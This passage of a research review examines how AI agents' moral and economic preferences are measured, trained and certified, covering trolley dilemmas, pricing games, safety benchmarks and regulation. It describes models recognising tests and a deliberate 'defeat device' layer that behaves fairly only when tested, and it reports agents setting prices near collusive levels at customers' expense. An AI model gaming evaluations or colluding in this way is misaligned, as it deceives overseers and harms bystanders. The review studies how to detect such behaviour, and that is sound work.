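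The countries form Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Researchers estimate how much each feature, such as age or the number of people, affects the choice, then rescale the estimates so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. For sparing the larger group, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0. Japan's respondents still favour saving more people, but less strongly than respondents in any other ranked country.

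Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models on such dilemmas in 107 languages. They measured six preferences, including those for humans over pets, young over old and high over low status. They calculated the distance between each model's preferences and people's, which can range from 0 to 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, or a gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. The distance was only weakly related to how many people speak a language. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English.

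GPT-4o Mini did badly mainly because its preferences were close to all or nothing. The method may have exaggerated this, because Jin and colleagues set the models to always give their most likely answer. A model that leaned only slightly towards saving women would have chosen them in every dilemma between women and men. Newer models have since replaced all 19 models the study tested.

A model can be close to people on average without following the differences between countries. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether models follow these differences, using dilemmas about whom a robot should help first. In one, the robot can evacuate either three wheelchair users or one from a hotel. Four models made 57,600 decisions in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico.

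For every pair of countries, the researchers checked whether the model favoured the larger, younger or higher-status side more often when answering for the country where people favour it more strongly. The share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order was 0.086, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship. Mistral Large scored highest, at 0.315. When the choice was between many people and few, the models often gave identical answers for all four countries, and GPT-4o did so in 83% of cases.

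Ng and Kasneci also report that calibration was nearly twice as good in English and Spanish (about 31%) as in Chinese and Japanese (about 18%). This gap depends on their definition, which requires a result to be in the right order relative to the other countries and the model to choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. If only the order counts, Japanese does best at 44%, followed by Spanish at 40%, English at 39% and Chinese at 37%. The second requirement is reasonable, because people in all four countries favour those sides overall, but they expressed that preference about fatal crashes and might not apply it to help from a robot.

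Asking a model to reason step by step sometimes made the order worse. The order improved consistently only when the prompt included examples of how people in the country tend to choose. These prompts nearly supplied the answer, so the improvement shows that a model can follow a description of local preferences, but not that it can reproduce them without one.

Other tests had mixed results. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models wrote morals for the same stories in several languages, and nearly all the models' morals varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of 14 languages. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) found no link between models' moral reasoning and countries' institutions when the prompts mentioned institutions explicitly. When the situation was ambiguous, the differences between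 languages grew and, with one exception, matched real differences between institutions. The language of a prompt may therefore carry some local information, but a developer can't rely on translation to adapt an agent.

She also has to decide whether the agent should adapt. An agent that followed the Moral Machine data would favour high-status people more in Mexico than in Japan, and Jin and colleagues stress that the data describe what people chose, not how a system should act. If people within a country disagree, a national average has the same weakness as the $2.50 gift.

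### Expecting the agent to agree

Users who know how an agent chooses could avoid a poor match by not delegating decisions to one that chooses differently from them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia had 300 US residents make nine economic decisions and then predict what GPT-4o would choose, on average, for a human user. Participants earned 10 cents for an accurate prediction. The table shows five of the decisions.

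| Decision | People's choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that would replace 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

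In eight of the nine decisions, the average prediction moved only 8–20% of the way from people's choices to GPT-4o's. For the bet with a 35% chance of winning, it moved in the wrong direction. Another 300 people who predicted human choices did much better, so poor prediction skills alone don't explain the errors.

The last row also shows that one measurement reveals little about a model. GPT-4o cooperated in only 10% of cases here, but it opened with cooperation 97% of the time in Lu and colleagues' sequential games. The 10% comes from a game in which both players moved at the same time, the payoffs were different, and GPT-4o was prompted to choose on behalf of a busy user.

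Individuals also expected the model to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. The same pattern appeared in a dictator game that participants had not played themselves, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. Some of this may be sensible, because a person's own choice is a clue to what people in general choose, and so perhaps to what a model trained on human text will choose. But the model had no information about the individual user, and people who used such tools more often did not predict its choices any better.

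These beliefs can lead people to delegate when they shouldn't. In He, Shorrer and Xia's theoretical model, the best action depends on both the situation and the user, and the loss is the squared distance from it. Suppose the best action for the average person varies between situations with a standard deviation of 10, and the AI always finds it. A user who always wants 12 more than the average person loses 144 by delegating. She would lose only 100 on average by ignoring the details and doing what usually suits her, so she should never delegate. But if she believes that the AI shares 40% of her difference from the average, she expects to lose only about 52 by delegating. She will then delegate whenever the effort of working out the best action herself would outweigh that loss.

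A user who wants 17 more than average expects to lose 104 if she delegates, so she makes the decision herself and loses at most 100 on average. She can therefore end up better off than the user whose preferences are closer to the AI's.

Improving the AI can do harm in a similar way. Imagine a user with average preferences who notices only 15% of the AI's bias. If its choices are always off by 70, she thinks they are off by 10.5 and doesn't delegate. If a new version is off by 60, she thinks it is off by 9 and may start delegating, with a loss of 3,600 instead of at most 100. A developer could reduce this risk by showing each user several decisions the agent would make before it acts for her, especially those that differ from her own past choices.

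## Testing trained preferences in moral, market and safety settings

Sample decisions help a user only if the agent behaves the same way in real ones. Training on small games raises the same problem. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas, but nobody will deploy an agent to play them, so a developer needs the trained preference to carry over to other kinds of decisions, such as which car to buy or what price to charge. The team tested whether it did in dilemmas about self-driving cars, in a simulated market and on four safety benchmarks.

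### Approving of a car and buying it

In studies published in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers, but prefer to buy cars that protect passengers. The researchers described a car that must either swerve, killing its passengers, or stay on course, killing a larger number of pedestrians.

Lu and colleagues put questions from two of these studies to GPT-4o and to both fine-tuned agents, 200 times each. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers added a message that the scenarios were hypothetical and part of a research study. In the first study, with one passenger and 10 pedestrians, all three models called swerving the moral choice in every run, compared with 74–79% of people. That result can't distinguish the agents from one another. In the second, the respondent rides with a family member or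 a coworker towards 20 pedestrians. All the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Answer | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of saving more lives (family) | 60 | 96 | 100 | 94 |
| Approves of saving more lives (coworker) | 66 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Would buy the life-saving car (family) | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Would buy the life-saving car (coworker) | 36.5 | 71 | 87.5 | 67 |
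| Would buy the protective car (family) | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Would buy the protective car (coworker) | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

None of the models reproduces the human reversal, since all three prefer the life-saving car in both situations. The self-interested agent's average of 20 is only superficially similar to the human 27. Its answers have a standard deviation of 40, which is possible with that average only if every answer was 0 or 100, so it must have answered 100 in 40 runs and 0 in the other 160. It never chose the protective car either, so in most runs it would have bought neither.

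The February 2026 tables do not support the claim in Chen and colleagues' governance paper that the moral agent tracks human moral judgments more closely than the other two models do. GPT-4o without fine-tuning is closest to people in six of the tables' 12 comparisons, the moral agent in three and the self-interested agent in one, with ties in the other two. On a common scale of 0 to 100, the average gap from people is 26 points for GPT-4o, 31 for the moral agent and 32 for the self-interested agent. The claim holds for the approval ratings in the second study, where the moral agent is one or two points closer to people than GPT-4o is, but still more than 30 points away.

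Undated talk slides by Chen, Lu and Hansen, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Kantian Preferences*, go further and describe the moral agent's match with people as almost perfect. The slide on the car test gives percentages for people but only verbal descriptions of the models. Its self-interested agent is more likely to spare the passenger, unlike the one in the February tables. The slides probably describe earlier agents, because they put the moral agent's Kantian weight at 0.999 rather than 0.41. They also give GPT-4o the same envy and guilt estimates as the governance paper, so that paper's claim may also be based on those earlier agents.

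A fairer test is whether each agent follows its own formula, since the training was not meant to make agents match people. *Homo economicus* sits in the car in both situations, so it should always want the protective car, and who sits beside it should not matter. The self-interested agent fails on both counts. Lu and colleagues describe the shift from 20 to 87.5 as consistent with self-interest under changing stakes, but that requires counting a relative's life as part of the agent's own payoff, which would give the agent even more reason to buy the protective car.

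The prediction for *homo moralis* depends on how one translates the formula. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and that if everyone bought the same car it would be equally likely to be any of the 22 people involved. With a Kantian weight of 0.5, the two cars score

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/22 ≈ 0.55 for the protective car, and

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20/22 ≈ 0.45 for the life-saving car

It would narrowly choose the protective car and would switch only if the weight were above 0.55. Under this translation, the moral agent also departs from its formula. GPT-4o was about as willing to buy the life-saving car before training, so fine-tuning may have left this preference unchanged.

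Training did remove one oddity. When GPT-4o was the passenger, it predicted in 11% of runs that manufacturers would program the car to stay on course, compared with 49% when someone else was the passenger. The fine-tuned agents' figures were all between 0% and 8%. Both agents changed this way, so the moral formula can't be the reason.

### Prices in a simulated market

The market test is closer to the training games than it looks. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

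100 × exp(8 − 4p₁) / (exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units, and the formula for the second is the mirror image. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' total profit, is 1.93.

Suppose each firm could charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns 33.7 per round. If both charge the competitive price, each earns 22.3. If they charge different prices, the firm with the lower price earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8. (The figures of 44.6 and 67.5 that the paper's captions label as profits per agent are totals for both firms.) The payoffs are in the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, with high prices as cooperation, but here cooperation makes customers, who are not players, pay more.

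In each round, a model received the prices and profits from up to 100 previous rounds, along with its own notes, and then set a price. Lu and colleagues used two prompts from earlier research. One stressed protecting long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. Each pairing played three runs of 300 rounds, and the table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

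| Pairing | Profit prompt | Exploration prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against itself | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested agent against itself | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent against itself | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Self-interested agent against moral agent | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Moral agent against self-interested agent | 1.68 | 1.49 |

The two papers describe these results differently. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-4o's price sometimes rose above the monopoly level and that the self-interested agent settled at monopoly pricing. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's prices did not exceed the monopoly level, and contrast this with a 2024 study of GPT-4 by Fish and colleagues. The self-interested agents' average price of 1.73 is only a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

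Moral agents charged the least under both prompts when they played each other, which is good for customers but is not what the *homo moralis* formula predicts. In a single round, *homo moralis* with a weight of 0.5 gives equal weight to its own profit at the rival's expected price and to the profit it would earn if both firms charged the same price. The first consideration alone leads to a price of 1.47 and the second to 1.93, and two such players would settle at about 1.71. The moral agents charged less than that under both prompts. Lu and colleagues describe the lowest prices as consistent with Kantian morality. That makes sense if the agent considers everyone in the market, including customers, but none of the training games had a bystander.

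The moral agent hardly changed its price once it had settled on one, so a low average may instead reflect where it happened to settle. Three runs are too few to rule this out. Each average uses 60 prices per agent, but prices in neighbouring rounds depend on one another, so the effective sample size is closer to three. For the mixed pairing, the number of runs is given as three in the text but two in a caption.

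The prompt affected prices at least as much as the training did. Switching from the profit prompt to the exploration prompt lowered GPT-4o's price by 0.31, while replacing both GPT-4o agents with moral ones under the profit prompt lowered it by 0.20. The moral agent also charged more against a self-interested agent than against another moral agent. At the average prices under the profit prompt, it earned about 28.5 per round, while its self-interested rival earned about 30.5.

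### Large gains on safety benchmarks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, from 0.22 to 0.84, close to the 0.88 of OpenAI's o1. On BBQ, which tests whether stereotypes lead a model to wrong answers, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.97 on questions that contained enough information to answer. The fine-tuned model also fully answered 96% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, up from 92%. Its factual accuracy and rate of false answers on SimpleQA barely changed.

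These would be remarkable gains from 400 examples of a game with no jailbreaks or stereotypes in it. Chen and colleagues attribute them to the Kantian training. This is possible, since narrow training can have broad effects. They cite work in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated tasks. But the appendix by Lu and colleagues reports scores for only one "fine-tuned" model and doesn't say which agent it was. Without scores for both agents, readers can't tell whether the Kantian training caused the gains, because the self-interested agent may have improved just as much.

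Differences in test conditions could also matter. It is unclear from the appendix whether the team reran GPT-4o under the same conditions or took its score from an earlier publication. This could make a large difference on StrongREJECT, because the score for each prompt depends on the 10% of jailbreaks that work best. If 27 of 30 jailbreaks fail on a prompt and the other three fully succeed, the model scores zero on that prompt, but it would get a perfect score if those three were left out of the test. Chance is a less likely explanation, since a score of 0.84 on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 points.

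The fine-tuned model might also have become worse at following strange instructions. Many jailbreaks require a model to decode text or play an elaborate role, and a model trained on short game codes might fail to do so and give a reply that is harmless only because it is useless. The XSTest result is evidence against a general loss of ability, but its requests are in plain language. Putting harmless questions inside the same jailbreaks would settle this, since a model that has become safer should still answer them. The worked solutions might also have taught the model to reason before it answers, which might help on BBQ whatever the reasoning was about.

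Several controls would separate these explanations if the researchers tested every version with the same prompts, jailbreaks and judge:

| Version to test | What an equally large gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | The test conditions changed, not the model |
| Fine-tuned on 400 arithmetic problems with worked solutions | Practice at reasoning, or fine-tuning itself, is enough |
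| Fine-tuned on the same games with random answers | The format matters, not the choices |
| Fine-tuned on self-interested answers | Learning to compare payoffs matters, not morality |

The random-answer version is the most informative, because it keeps nearly everything except the preference.

The team that trained the agents also ran all three tests, so having an independent group repeat them on a current model would be more useful than adding a fifth benchmark. Related work gives reason for caution, because the largest model that Singh rewarded for moral behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas became less accurate at judging whether actions were wrong.

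### Whether measured preferences predict later behaviour

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether preferences measured in one setting predict behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences in tasks designed for the purpose, then tried to predict their play in strategic games. Without special instructions, the models seemed to care less about others and the environment in the games than in the tasks, and they favoured their own payoff more strongly than predicted. Persona instructions produced recognizable priorities, but their strength varied by model and game. Predictions for games left out of the fitting improved when the researchers estimated preferences from the models' behaviour instead of assuming that the models had the preferences described in their instructions.

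*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a similar gap. It ranks outcomes by how much a model prefers them, promises the model either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome for succeeding at a writing task, and has judges compare the quality of the writing without knowing which outcome was promised. The paper also discusses a study in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed. A model's preferences can therefore help predict what it recommends even if they don't predict its performance on a task.

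Models can predict an opponent's next move, or explain that two players should take turns, and then fail to act on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". Similarly, an agent that states a moral rule correctly may still break it when it has to choose.

Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, recording habits such as whether they asked clarifying questions or stated their assumptions. The profiles stayed recognizable even when the researchers built them from entirely different sets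 of tasks.

The results are easier to reconcile if measured preferences carry over better to similar tasks. *AgentHabit* measured agents' habits in everyday work and looked for the same habits in more everyday work. The failures occurred when agents moved from answering questions to playing games, or from ranking outcomes to writing. A developer should therefore measure a preference in tasks as close as possible to the agent's job, and treat a utility function estimated from laboratory games as a hypothesis about how the agent will behave in that job.

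Newer models may make this easier. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. They rewrote the question in 68 ways that should not affect a real preference. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but on its own measures larger numbers mean less stability.)

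Newer models also came closer to maximizing the average payoff, and Mikaelson and colleagues believe this is why they are more stable. The drawback is that some of these models treated every risky choice as arithmetic, even where the scenario involved legal limits. The researchers also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict whether a model will take risks as an agent, such as cheating to earn a reward.

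### Models that recognize the test

A model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. This was easy to tell in the tests above, because the model was welcomed to an experiment in the game prompt and told in the car prompt that nobody would be harmed. These tests therefore could not show whether the fine-tuned agents would choose differently with real passengers.

Chen and colleagues consider a more deliberate version, in which a company adds a layer to its agent that recognizes famous games and plays them fairly. They propose varying the payoffs and wording, and also treating such a layer as the law treats defeat devices, which make a car's engine run cleanly only during an emissions test. The company would then be guilty of evading the test even if its agent scored well.

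Both safeguards have gaps. Fair play that ignores payoffs is suspicious but doesn't prove intent, since GPT-4o showed nearly the same pattern without any sign of cheating. A more carefully designed layer could also respond to payoffs, for instance by repaying trust whenever this means giving up fewer than 30 points. A model can also learn to recognize tests during ordinary training, without anybody building a device to do it, and then nobody would obviously be at fault under the defeat-device rule.

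An evaluator can check whether an agent behaves differently when a task looks like a test. She could write the same decision as a laboratory game and as a routine business task, with realistic invoices and messages, then ask separate copies of the model how likely each version is to be a test. If the agent repays trust much more often in the versions the copies consider tests, its score on the laboratory game is a poor guide to its behaviour at work. This check is imperfect because the business version may also differ in other ways that affect the choice.

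### A protocol for testing an agent

Before any test, the developer should write down what the chosen utility function prescribes in the new setting, and what a simple rule such as "always cooperate" would do there. Otherwise she can explain almost any result afterwards, as the car and pricing tests show. She should also choose cases where the two predictions differ, set the pass mark in advance, and run the untrained model alongside the trained one. The test itself has five parts:

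1. **New payoffs.** Draw them at random and check whether the agent's choices change where the formula changes its answer. For a pricing agent, this means varying costs and demand, so that an agent that has merely learned to charge about 1.5 will fail.
2. **New wording.** Keep the payoffs and swap the labels, the order of the options and the agent's role. Include versions that hide the social setting, since Cook and colleagues found that models became more selfish when a division of money looked like a currency exchange.
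3. **New domain.** Choose a decision with a different structure, preferably one from the agent's future job. The pricing game is only a partial test because it resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Including people who are affected but have no move, such as customers, would make it a harder one.
4. **Human comparison.** Give people the same questions, with real stakes where possible. Compare how answers vary between people and between situations, as well as the averages. The self-interested agent's 20 would not have passed for a human answer in such a comparison.
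5. **Repeated runs.** Fifty runs measure a rate of 27% to within about 12 percentage points, and 300 runs to within about 5. In a market, a whole run counts as one observation. If the average price varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, three runs leave a margin of about 0.12 either way, which is more than the difference between the two fine-tuned agents. Twenty runs reduce it to about 0.02.

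Different models need separate tests. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which no bidder can do better than by bidding what the item is worth to them. One model did this in all 30 trials. Another did it in only one trial, although its other bids were close to that value. The item went to the bidder who valued it most in every trial, so checking only the outcome would have missed the difference.

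### Certifying agents before use

Chen and colleagues want to make this kind of testing a form of regulation. An accredited evaluator would get controlled access to a model, estimate its preferences using games, and test it in simulations of the market or institution where it will work. The company would not have to publish its code or weights. They base the idea on bank stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank would survive a bad scenario without needing to know what its managers believe.

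Each certificate would cover a "deployment envelope" consisting of the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the field of use and the decisions the agent may make. If any of these changed, the certificate would expire or the agent would need a new test. Standards would differ by field. A pricing agent might have to stay near the competitive price, while an agent that handles other people's money would have to pass versions of the trust game.

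They describe two ways to get companies to take part. The lighter one offers a safe harbour to developers who disclose information about their reward model, pass the benchmarks and document their tests. If the agent later causes harm, a court would presume that the developer was not negligent unless someone showed otherwise. The stronger one requires insurance for high-impact systems, on the theory that insurers would demand certificates and pay for better tests.

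The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that passing the games predicts good conduct at work. Chen and colleagues offer the car, market and safety tests as early evidence that it does, but this evidence is too weak to support a legal presumption. The agents departed from their formulas in the first two tests, and the third lacks the controls needed to explain its gains. The governance paper's account of the car and pricing results also differs from the February tables, so a regulator should insist on the data behind any certificate, not just a summary.

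A second difficulty is that the envelope may have to cover many conditions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a model's preferences from its internal activity. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but the order flipped when the model took on an evil persona. If a persona can reverse a preference, the certificate has to fix the persona as well, and perhaps restrict what users can type. Companies that revise their prompts every week would then have to retest constantly, or run a quick automatic test after small changes and a full one after large changes.

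The envelope, as described, also doesn't account for the agent's opponents. Moral agents that met the standard when competing with each other might charge higher prices against a self-interested rival, as they did in the simulation. An evaluator could test an agent against a range of existing opponents, but not against future products.

The safe harbour may also be unfair, because it would shift the burden of proof to the injured person, who usually has less access to the model than the company does. Evaluators will also have a reason to be lenient if companies choose and pay them. A regulator could assign evaluators at random and limit the presumption to harms that the test was designed to detect.

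Some rules are easier to enforce while the agent is working. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a layer that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before the other party receives it. In their trials, this made outcomes less variable for both models without retraining either. Such a layer could block an offer that leaves the agent's own side worse off than no deal. But a price of 1.84 is a valid message, so detecting collusion would still require tracking prices over many rounds and comparing them with an estimate of the competitive price.
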